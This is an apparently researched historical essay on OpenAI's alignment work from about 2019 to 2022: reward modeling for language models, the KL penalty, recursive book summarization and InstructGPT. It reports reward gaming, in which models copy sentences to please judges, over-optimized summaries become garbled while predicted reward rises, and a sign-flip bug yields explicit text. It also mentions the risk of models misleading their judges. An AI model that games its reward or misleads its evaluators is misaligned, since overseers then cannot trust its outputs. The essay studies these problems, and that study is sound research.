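On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which became the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had coauthored both Atari papers with Leike. Leike joined OpenAI within weeks, after four years at DeepMind, according to Filan in the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

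Christiano left OpenAI in the same period. The OpenAI Foundation says that he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on April 27 that he was working full-time at his new nonprofit. A few days later, in an online question-and-answer session titled *AMA*, he said he was less in the loop at OpenAI than he had been "a few months ago", so he probably left in January or February. In the comments on the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one reader reported that Christiano had announced his departure the day before, and another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

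Leike and Christiano could therefore have overlapped at OpenAI for four months at most, and probably did for only a few weeks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that both men managed the team, which must mostly mean that one took over from the other.

Christiano said he left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that he would probably have left sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the team. He added that leaving around the same time as others was not entirely a coincidence, since many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had gone.

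Leike has said less about his own reasons. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In December 2019, explaining how he approached research, he told the Future of Life Institute that people working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds artificial general intelligence, because they need to understand the technology in detail and can't add safety later. DeepMind was also trying to build such a system, so the remark explains why he would want to work inside a leading laboratory, but not why he changed laboratories.

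### The team Leike joined

Christiano had described the work of the Reflection team in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a post from autumn 2020. The team had seven members, and about 70 other people provided the human feedback for training. OpenAI had released GPT-3 that May and was selling access to it. Christiano argued that this gave the company a commercial reason to care about alignment, because customers would rather have a model that tries to help them than one that predicts the next word of internet text. One commenter disagreed and wanted to buy the best possible text predictor, unaffected by anyone else's idea of helpfulness. Christiano replied that only a minority of customers' applications needed a prediction of what people write online.

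The team spent 20% of its effort on applying basic alignment methods to the commercial product, 20% on conceptual research and experiments with debates between people, and 60% on tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate. All of this work built on two papers that had adapted reward modeling to language models.

### Reward modeling for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a policy, like the one that plays Atari, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. The reward model scored every step in Atari, but for text it usually gives one score to the finished passage. The reward model for text is a language model altered to output a number instead of a next token.

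A pretrained language model also starts with a skill, unlike an Atari agent. It has learned to write fluently from a huge amount of text, so people have outputs worth comparing from the start. But reinforcement learning can destroy this fluency. If the reward model overrates some odd string of words, training will push the policy toward producing it.

OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ written in response, the policy trains on

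$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy generates $y$, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model generates it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the texts the policy generates is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the penalty a KL penalty.

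Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the policy can write either of two summaries:

| | Reward model's score | Probability relative to starting model | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible summary | 2.0 | 4 times as likely | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Odd string that the reward model overrates | 3.0 | 1,000 times as likely | 3.45 | −0.45 |

The odd string has the higher score but the lower final reward, so training moves the policy back toward the sensible summary.

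The penalty has limits, which are visible in the policy that would maximize the average of this reward exactly. That policy writes each text with a probability proportional to

$$\rho(y \mid x) \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies a text's odds by about 7.4. Suppose the odd string is a million times less likely than the sensible summary under the starting model. If the reward model scores the string one point too high, it is still about 135,000 times less likely. But if the score is ten points too high, the odds rise by a factor of about 485 million, and the policy will write the string almost every time. The penalty protects against small errors in the reward model and against errors on texts that the starting model would practically never write, but it protects much less against fluent texts that people wrongly like.

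### Copying as a way to please the judges

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested the method at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. People saw four possible texts and picked the best. The researchers assumed that the chance of a person picking a text was the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores, which extends the Atari formula from two options to four.

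In the first tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a given style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. About 5,000 human judgments were enough to train the model. For the cheerful style, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and to those of a model trained on an existing sentiment classifier's scores 77% of the time. The second result showed that the human feedback had captured something the classifier missed.

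Summarizing news articles and Reddit posts was harder. After 60,000 judgments, the model had learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the original and to skip irrelevant openings. The judges liked the results; the researchers had asked them to check for accuracy, and a copied sentence is accurate and quick to check. But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and they suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb. As with the contractors who judged Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model learned the judges' preferences, and the researchers discovered only afterward that these differed from their own.

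A coding mistake showed that the KL penalty keeps a model's writing fluent but doesn't protect its content. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the texts people would like least. The penalty still kept the writing from becoming gibberish. The researchers had told the judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep and noticed the mistake only when training had finished.

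### Better judges and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the problem with the judges by training the labelers more carefully, staying in close contact with them and checking their judgments throughout. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This is reassuring about the labelers, but it also shows that the choice between two short summaries is often a matter of opinion.

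The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained a model by behavioral cloning on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained the reward model on the comparisons and used reinforcement learning to improve the policy, with the KL penalty discouraging drift from the cloned model.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the Reddit users' summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size trained to imitate those summaries did so in 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer than the users', which gave them room for more information, but the researchers estimated that people would still prefer them about 65% of the time at equal length. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles without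 further training on news.

These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Wu and colleagues point out that the Reddit summaries are often poor, so beating them is much easier than beating a careful writer's summaries. They also note that the 2020 paper didn't test whether a similar number of high-quality demonstrations would have worked as well as the comparisons.

In another experiment in the 2020 paper, one directly relevant to reward hacking, the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the predicted reward kept rising, but people liked the summaries less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human judgment. The most heavily optimized summaries were garbled and full of misspellings.

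Frozen reward models had broken down like this in Atari, where continuous feedback was the remedy. The 2019 language experiments had also updated the reward model during policy training on some tasks, but this complicated the software and made the quality of the judgments harder to control. In 2020 the team collected comparisons in large batches, so the reward model stayed fixed during each run of reinforcement learning. The KL penalty partly replaced continuous feedback by keeping the policy from moving too far from the texts that people had judged.

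### The book project began before Leike arrived

The team's hiring post strongly suggests that Leike did not bring the recursive step to OpenAI, because work on it was already under way. The team spent the 60% of its effort devoted to hard-to-evaluate tasks on "training models that summarize more text than human trainers have time to read". Christiano described the approach as using weaker systems, working on shorter passages, to help oversee stronger systems working on longer ones. The team had already built software that sampled text from books, collected several people's answers to questions about it, ran a language model on those answers and showed the results to another person for evaluation.

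The book paper is further evidence that the project was well under way when Leike took over. All its authors except Leike had also written the 2020 summarization paper. Wu and colleagues thank Ben Mann for help with their initial dataset, and a comment on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* lists Mann among the people who had left by early 2021. Leike did, however, manage the team for most of the period between his arrival and the paper's publication in September 2021.

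The move also didn't carry reward modeling from agents to language models, because OpenAI had published both preference papers before it. The author lists show how the work was divided:

| Work | Christiano | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons, 2017 | First author | Second author |
| Comparisons and demonstrations in Atari, 2018 | Not an author | Second author |
| Iterated amplification experiment, 2018 | First author | Not an author |
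| Recursive reward modeling proposal, 2018 | Not an author | First author |
| Preference training of GPT-2, 2019 | Coauthor | Not an author |
| Summarizing Reddit posts, 2020 | Last author | Not an author |
| Summarizing books, 2021 | Coauthor and manager | Coauthor and manager |

Short biographies tend to obscure this division. *Jan Leike*, a profile from the alignment research training program MATS, credits Leike with prototyping reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind. *Paul Christiano*, from the AI model evaluation organization METR, credits Christiano with leading the research on the 2017 paper. Both can be true, since researchers at the two laboratories wrote the paper together. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, also credits him with foundational work on the method. Credit for applying the method to language models belongs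 to Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and their colleagues at OpenAI.

Leike has a stronger claim to credit for the team's work after he arrived. Christiano's departure could have ended that work, and one commenter wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. In the spring of 2021, Christiano said that the team still existed under Leike and that he was fairly enthusiastic about its work. Leike later wrote on his home page that he had developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research.

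His 2018 proposal fit clearly into that approach. In September 2021 TDS's *Jan Leike* (2021), a podcast episode about alignment at OpenAI, devoted eight minutes to recursive reward modeling. Two years later Leike told Filan that it was a typical example of scalable oversight, alongside debate and iterated amplification. He told Wiblin that using AI to assist human evaluation was "one of our main directions". In his example, people could use ordinary reward modeling to train a model that finds bugs in code, then use it to help them judge a model that writes software.

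Christiano's team was already working on both debate and assisted evaluation, so OpenAI might have taken the same direction without Leike. His clearest contribution was probably to keep the program going after its founder left, and to make assisted evaluation a central part of the company's plans.

### From agents to text

The move changed Leike's agenda more than OpenAI's. In 2019, he told the Future of Life Institute that DeepMind focused on agents and OpenAI on question answering. He said people would want to build agents, so alignment researchers couldn't work only on systems that answer questions. He suggested aiming for an agent that could do most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. Even sending an email involves a long series of decisions about which pages to open, which links to click and which characters to type.

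A language model of 2020 made only the last kind of decision, which removed several of the problems DeepMind had studied in 2019 and 2020. A summarizer can't fall off a ledge while exploring or move the blocks that record its reward. Nobody has to train a simulator of its surroundings, because they consist of a prompt and the words it has written so far, and the reward model can take all of this as input. Reward gaming remained a problem, as did the danger that a model would learn to mislead its judges.

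Success in this simpler setting is also weak evidence that people could supervise an agent whose actions have distant or delayed effects, because a reader can in principle check a summary against the original.

By 2023 Leike was relying less on long sequences of actions. He told Filan that an AI system could do valuable alignment research through small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. The system would only have to optimize over the next few thousand tokens, and people could combine many such tasks into a larger project. He also described work at OpenAI in which people gave feedback on every step of a mathematical solution. This gives a system more detailed guidance but less freedom than judging outcomes, which the 2018 proposal had favored. Leike said it was very unclear whether step-by-step feedback could compete in the long run with training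 on the final result alone.

Text had an advantage for the recursive step because summarizing a book was the kind of test task that Leike's team at DeepMind had lacked. A labeler rarely has time to read a whole book, but a model that can summarize a few pages can also summarize a series of summaries, and a person can read those summaries in minutes.

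## Summarizing whole books with GPT-3, 2021

In September 2021, the OpenAI team that Leike had taken over from Christiano published its results on summarizing books. Wu and colleagues had chosen a task that people can do but that is hardly practical to supervise because it takes so long. Their labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write a summary. Reading and summarizing a book took over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks into which the team divided the work.

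Existing summaries would not have been enough, because the collections that researchers had taken from online study guides covered only a few hundred well-known books. GPT-3 also couldn't process a whole book at once. It could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, and the books in the training set, mostly novels, averaged over 100,000 words.

OpenAI announced the results in the post *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), calling them "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". Unlike the 2018 puzzle experiment on iterated amplification, the project used human judges. The researchers chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of text to summarize.

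### From 200 passages to one summary

A fixed program divides each book and the model writes all the summaries. A typical book goes through four stages:

1. The program cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries at a time, which gives about 20 new texts. The model summarizes each of these in at most 192 tokens.
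3. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries at a time, which gives about three texts. The model now has up to 384 tokens for each summary.
4. The program joins the three results, and the model summarizes the whole book, again in at most 384 tokens.

This makes a tree of tasks, with the 200 passages as leaves at height 0 and the later stages at heights 1, 2 and 3. GPT-3's small window largely determines the tree's shape, since 13 leaf summaries of 128 tokens already come to 1,664 tokens. At the top, the model works from at most about 1,150 tokens, or roughly 1% of the book's length.

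A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many summaries of the preceding text as fit in its input. To summarize pages 5 and 6, for example, it gets those two pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4, but nothing from later in the book.

*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough to need only two levels of summaries above the leaves. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the play has 25,433 words, its 72 leaf summaries total 5,809, the seven summaries of those total 692, and the final summary has 116.

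Every task in the tree is to turn a text into a shorter one, so a single model can do them all. Using one model worked better than using separate models for heights 0 and 1. The tree also lets a reader check a fact in the final summary by finding it in the summaries one level down and tracing it from there to a passage in the book.

### Feedback on one summary at a time

To collect a label for a task at height 1, the team first had its best existing model summarize the passages below it. A labeler read those summaries, then either wrote a summary of them or compared two that the model had written. The team then trained the model on these labels as in the earlier work on Reddit posts, again with a KL penalty. The improved model produced the inputs for the next round.

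The labelers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also looked for abstraction, or describing larger developments instead of listing events. To stop the model from gaining an advantage by writing more, the researchers told labelers to choose the summary that made better use of its length.

In reinforcement learning, each summary was a separate episode, and its reward had no effect on any other part of the tree. The algorithm therefore did not need to identify which of 200 leaf summaries had made the summary of a book worse. But the model also received no training signal about which details would matter later. A leaf summary that left out a vital clue could keep its high score even if the omission made the final summary wrong.

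Training moved up the tree in three phases:

- **First leaves.** The model trained on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book.
- **First subtree.** It also trained on the single task at height 1 that combines those passages.
- **Full tree.** It trained on tasks from every height.

The team moved to a higher level when the summaries looked good enough, with no fixed rule. Starting higher would have wasted labor because people would have been judging summaries of bad summaries.

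Training also started at the bottom of the tree because the model's input at height 1 is text that a model wrote at height 0. Each round of training changes these leaf summaries, so the inputs at height 1 no longer resemble the ones in the training data. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a term from a 2020 paper that Leike coauthored. The shift gets worse toward the end of a book and toward the top of the tree, where more of the input depends on what the model wrote earlier.

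The 2018 proposal had anticipated a version of this problem in which a helper trains on poor work and then has to assess better work. In the book project, the helper's output changes and the model that relies on it has to adjust. The researchers didn't measure the effect systematically, but they found that more training at height 0 generally led to better ratings at height 1, which suggests that the gain from better inputs outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones.

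### Comparisons against demonstrations

Wu and colleagues also tested whether labelers should spend their time on comparisons or demonstrations, a question the 2020 paper had left open. They ran the test on the first leaves with a 6-billion-parameter model, using the same labelers for both kinds of data.

A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A policy trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. So after about 10,000 demonstrations, adding comparisons helped more than adding demonstrations.

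Comparisons were also quicker to make than demonstrations. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 to write a summary and 1.5 to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice, including reading time, against 6.5 for a demonstration. The better model used 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, which took about 1,400 hours at those rates, compared with about 2,200 hours for 20,000 demonstrations.

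A comparison is about the model's own writing, so it probably bears more directly than a written summary on the mistakes the model still makes, even though it carries less than one bit of information and a summary may carry thousands. The result supports ordinary reward modeling but provides no evidence about the recursive step, since the labelers could read each 600-token passage in full.

### What readers of the whole books thought

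For the main test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. When they compared two model summaries of the same book, they agreed nearly 80% of the time on which was better.

The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, training each size in three ways: by behavioral cloning on the full tree, by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and by reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each model wrote three summaries per book, with the text cut into passages at different places each time. Moving these arbitrary cuts changed the summaries considerably.

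Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones. Reinforcement learning clearly beat behavioral cloning at the larger model size, but the gain was smaller at 6 billion parameters.

The published samples show what the scores mean. For *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, one summary by a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 6 overall and 6 for accuracy. It says Edward gets a letter from a man named Mark, who left him $7.3 million in his will. According to the best human summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane, and the money came from his brother. A randomly chosen summary by the behaviorally cloned model scored 1 because it repeated one sentence until the end.

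In a summary of *In an Instant* that scored 2, a character named Mo dies in a crash and later attends a wedding. In the novel, the narrator dies instead, and she watches the others as a ghost.

Nonfiction was easier for the models to summarize. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but four of them ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by the average rating of the models' summaries.

### BookSum and NarrativeQA

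The team also tested its models on BookSum, a collection of books with human-written summaries. ROUGE scores measure how much of the wording a summary shares with the human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence of words. BERTScore compares meanings using a language model's internal representations of the words. T5, the strongest earlier model in the table, had been trained on BookSum. The "oracle" uses the human summary to choose which sentences to copy from the book.

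| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
| Oracle | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 0.082 |
| OpenAI, 6 billion, full tree | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| OpenAI, 175 billion, full tree | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| OpenAI, 175 billion, first subtree | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |

The larger models set a new record on BookSum. However, Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had been trained on the books or their summaries. From reading the summary trees, they believed the summaries mostly followed the text the model was given.

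NarrativeQA tests whether a system can answer questions about books and film scripts. The researchers gave a separate question-answering model only the summaries. OpenAI first announced state-of-the-art results, then changed this to "competitive" after learning of earlier work with better results. KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021) still has the original wording. An existing system with far fewer parameters had a ROUGE-L score of 32.0, compared with 21.0 for OpenAI's main result.

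An appendix to the paper gives another reason to doubt the test. Without any summary, GPT-3 answered the questions well enough that it would have set the record on every measure except ROUGE-L. It evidently remembered many of the books. The summarizer relied on memory too. When the researchers replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter novel, including Voldemort's, the summarizer still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Memory could also cause errors. A summary of a new *Hunger Games* prequel mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

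In another small experiment, the researchers added a question to every step of the tree and told the model to answer it or summarize whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 final texts answered the question correctly, compared with 10 of 100 ordinary summaries. This result is encouraging for helper agents, since a helper would normally know what the person wants to find out. The drawback is that each new question requires another pass through the whole book.

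### Errors on the way up the tree

Most of the summaries contained important events but read like lists, without the connections that a human writer would make. The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also missed the point of some books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model had trouble with flashbacks and gave too much space to the early parts of a book.

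Some errors began in the leaf summaries, which each covered a single passage of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries.

A worse mistake in the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is that Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet. In the play, he buys it for himself and says he must use it at Juliet's grave. Anyone who reads that line without the surrounding scene could misunderstand it. Once a mistake like this enters a summary, the text that would correct it is not available at higher levels.

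Details can also be lost without a mistake at any single step. The summary of a mystery's second chapter may leave out a detail that seems trivial until the last chapter explains it. Two characters may fall in love through dozens of small gestures, each too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the book's summary leaves out the romance. Wu and colleagues thought that a model might learn to divide books better than their fixed program did, but doubted that this would solve the problem of scattered details.

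Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree. The researchers expected this because a book's summary accumulates errors from every level. In the toy model of error accumulation, $c$ was clearly above zero, but the researchers published no error rates by level that would show whether it was below 1.

### The unexplained drop

The 175-billion-parameter model did about as well on whole books after training on only the first subtree as it did after training on the full tree. Full-tree training should have helped with these problems, because it gave the model practice at the upper levels. But the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite training on more data.

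Wu and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Settings.** Computing costs had kept them from tuning the largest models much.
- **Noisy labels.** The summaries that labelers had to work from got worse higher up the tree. Labelers agreed with one another less often when they found those summaries less coherent, so the comparisons became less reliable.
- **Choice of tasks.** Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaves, though leaves make up the great majority of a real tree. The model could have become worse at them while improving higher up.

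The third explanation fits an earlier full-tree model, which traded some quality at the lower heights for better quality at the higher ones. But the last model's ratings fell at every height. Neither the reward model nor the behaviorally cloned starting model had become much worse on lower tasks. The researchers had no good hypothesis left, and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck in a single run.

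The finding about agreement among labelers may matter more than the drop. The argument for recursive reward modeling depends on helpers making people better judges, and here labelers agreed less when the help was less coherent.

### How close it came to the 2018 design

Wu and colleagues say that their method counts as a form of recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help people evaluate the higher ones. They also describe it as iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task. The second description fits better, as a comparison with the 2018 proposal shows:

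| | 2018 proposal | Book summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What gets divided | The evaluation | The task itself |
| Who divides it | A person, perhaps with the help of agents | A fixed program |
| The helper's task | Simpler than the main agent's and different from it | The same kind of task one level down, done by the same model |
| What the person judges from | The agent's work and the helpers' reports | The lower summaries, without the book |
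| The finished system | One agent that does the whole task | A model that has to work through the tree for every book |

The first difference matters most. The chip-designing agent in Leike's example would design the whole chip itself, but the book model only ever works on part of its task. At the top of the tree, it receives a few short summaries and can't recover anything they left out. How the program divides the book therefore limits how good the final summary can be, which is the kind of limit the 2018 proposal was meant to avoid.

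It is also debatable whether the labelers had any help. If the task at height 1 is to summarize a dozen short paragraphs, a labeler can judge the result without help. If the task is to summarize the 7,000 tokens of fiction behind those paragraphs, the paragraphs count as help, but the labeler had to trust them completely. Labelers had instructions to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so a summary that corrected the error about Romeo's poison using information about the play from outside that text should have lost points for accuracy.

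The reward at the top of the tree therefore measured agreement with the summaries below, which is only a proxy for agreement with the book. The researchers acknowledged this in an appendix, writing that labelers should ideally have judged each summary against the whole stretch of the book that it covers. Labelers could have used the model's lower summaries as an aid and checked the original wherever those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The reward for the final summary would then have measured agreement with the book itself. The researchers thought this would work especially well with a model that could also answer questions about the text.

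They gave three reasons for choosing the simpler version: the models had short context windows, and the alternative would have required more software and made the labelers' job harder. The short window was probably the most serious obstacle because it also limited the reward model. Labelers could have looked up a passage in chapter 3 and marked a summary down because of it, but a reward model that couldn't see the passage could not have connected the lower rating to it.

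The 40-book test partly makes up for this. Its judges had read the books, so their ratings were close to the true reward, like the hidden game score in the Atari experiments. But the researchers never used these ratings to train a model.

The recursion in the training was also shallower than the trees suggest. The first subtree includes one level of summaries of summaries and covers only about the first 6% of a typical book. Since training on it worked as well as training on the full tree, the experiment doesn't show that human feedback at heights 2 and 3 added anything. At those heights, the model may have applied what it had learned lower in the tree.

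The project showed that people can give useful feedback on a real task in 10 to 15 minutes by using material prepared by a model, and that the time needed for each label doesn't grow with the length of the book. No earlier experiment in this line of research had shown this. OpenAI had now built something like the plot-summarizing helper in the 2018 proposal's fantasy novel example, but hadn't yet used it to evaluate an agent that writes novels.

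### Book summaries in 2025 and 2026

Most books now fit into a single prompt, which largely removes the technical reason for the tree. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on summarizing 150 novels. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens, and every model could take in more than 500,000. The researchers matched each sentence of the models' summaries, and of plot summaries from Wikipedia, to the chapters it describes. The Wikipedia summaries left out 22% of chapters. GPT 5.4 left out 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, averaged over prompts with and without the text of the novel. Most models overemphasized endings, especially when they had the full text, whereas OpenAI's 2021 model had favored beginnings.

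Fu, Conde and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics both from the full text and from memory (*Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, 2026). The summaries written from the full text were usually more complete. For *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, however, AI judges often rated the summaries from memory higher, and the judges' verdicts generally matched the researchers' own reading of a sample.

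*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that people still write better summaries than the leading models of early 2026. Across five collections of documents, human judges ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more coherent. Coherence had been a main weakness in 2021. Only one of the five collections is long fiction, and it is in Chinese, so the result may not hold for English novels.

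Researchers still use trees of summaries for texts that exceed a model's context window, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) includes them as one of two standard methods. Repeated merging can still amplify a model's false statements, as Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They got better results from Llama 3.1 models by reintroducing relevant source passages during merging. This resembles what the OpenAI team had wanted to do for its labelers, but the passages help the model write the summary instead of helping a person judge it.

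Models can now also choose how to divide a text, which was an open question in 2021. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes recursive language models, which split a long text, write a question about each part and call themselves to answer it. On difficult tests with long inputs, GPT-5-mini used this way beat GPT-5 used normally and cost less per question. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), each call starts with an empty context and returns only its result. *MEMENTO* (2026) instead trains agents with small context windows to search a book and keep notes as they go. All three methods are meant to complete tasks, and none involves a person using the parts to judge the whole.

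Judging a book summary remains difficult even for models that can read the whole source. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell accurate summaries of fiction from ones with errors. On passages of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also tried cutting each summary into short pieces, matching each piece with the relevant part of the novel, and accepting the summary only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, to 75%, but the older DeepSeek-v3 fell from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the fall to small errors that add up over many judgments. If a model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound piece, it will reject about half of all sound summaries with 70 pieces.

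## Instruction following and models that criticize, 2022–2024

Alongside the book project, Leike's team applied ordinary reward modeling to the requests that customers sent to GPT-3. People could usually judge the answers without help. The team expected this to change as models improved, so it also began training models to point out flaws to human evaluators.

### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

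GPT-3 had learned to predict internet text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used reward modeling to make the model do what users intend. The paper took this definition of alignment from the 2018 proposal. Leike and Ryan Lowe led the team, and Christiano was a coauthor. OpenAI called the new models InstructGPT and announced the work in January 2022 as significant progress on alignment, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*.

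The training had three stages:

1. Labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to copy them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The policy trained by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for drifting away from the stage 1 model. The 31,000 prompts for this stage needed no human labels.

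Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since ranking nine responses to a prompt gives 36 pairs. But each response appears in eight of those pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and nearly half were requests to write something. About 40 contractors did the labeling. OpenAI chose them with a test of how well they recognized sensitive or harmful text. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

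The 2018 proposal assumed that users would judge their own agents. For InstructGPT, contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with this small group's preferences, not with human values in general.

### What the labelers preferred and what got worse

The labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other models of the same size.

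| Alternative | Share of comparisons that InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Many of the test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results hardly changed when customers had written the prompts for GPT-3, or when the judges were contractors who had supplied no training data.

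On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did no better without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers wrote that this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

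The training also lowered the model's scores on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and French-to-English translation. The researchers call such losses an alignment tax. The 2018 proposal's requirement that alignment be economical was meant to avoid them.

A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse the losses. What helped more was mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, so that the policy maximized

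$$\text{average of } R(x, y) \; + \; \gamma \times \text{average of } \log \pi(z)$$

Here $R(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ after subtracting the KL penalty, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, $\pi(z)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that passage, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. With this change, the model did better than GPT-3 on the test of sensible endings but still did worse on the other three tasks.

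The additional training for the final 175-billion-parameter model took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method therefore easily meets the 2018 proposal's requirement of being economical for tasks that people can judge.

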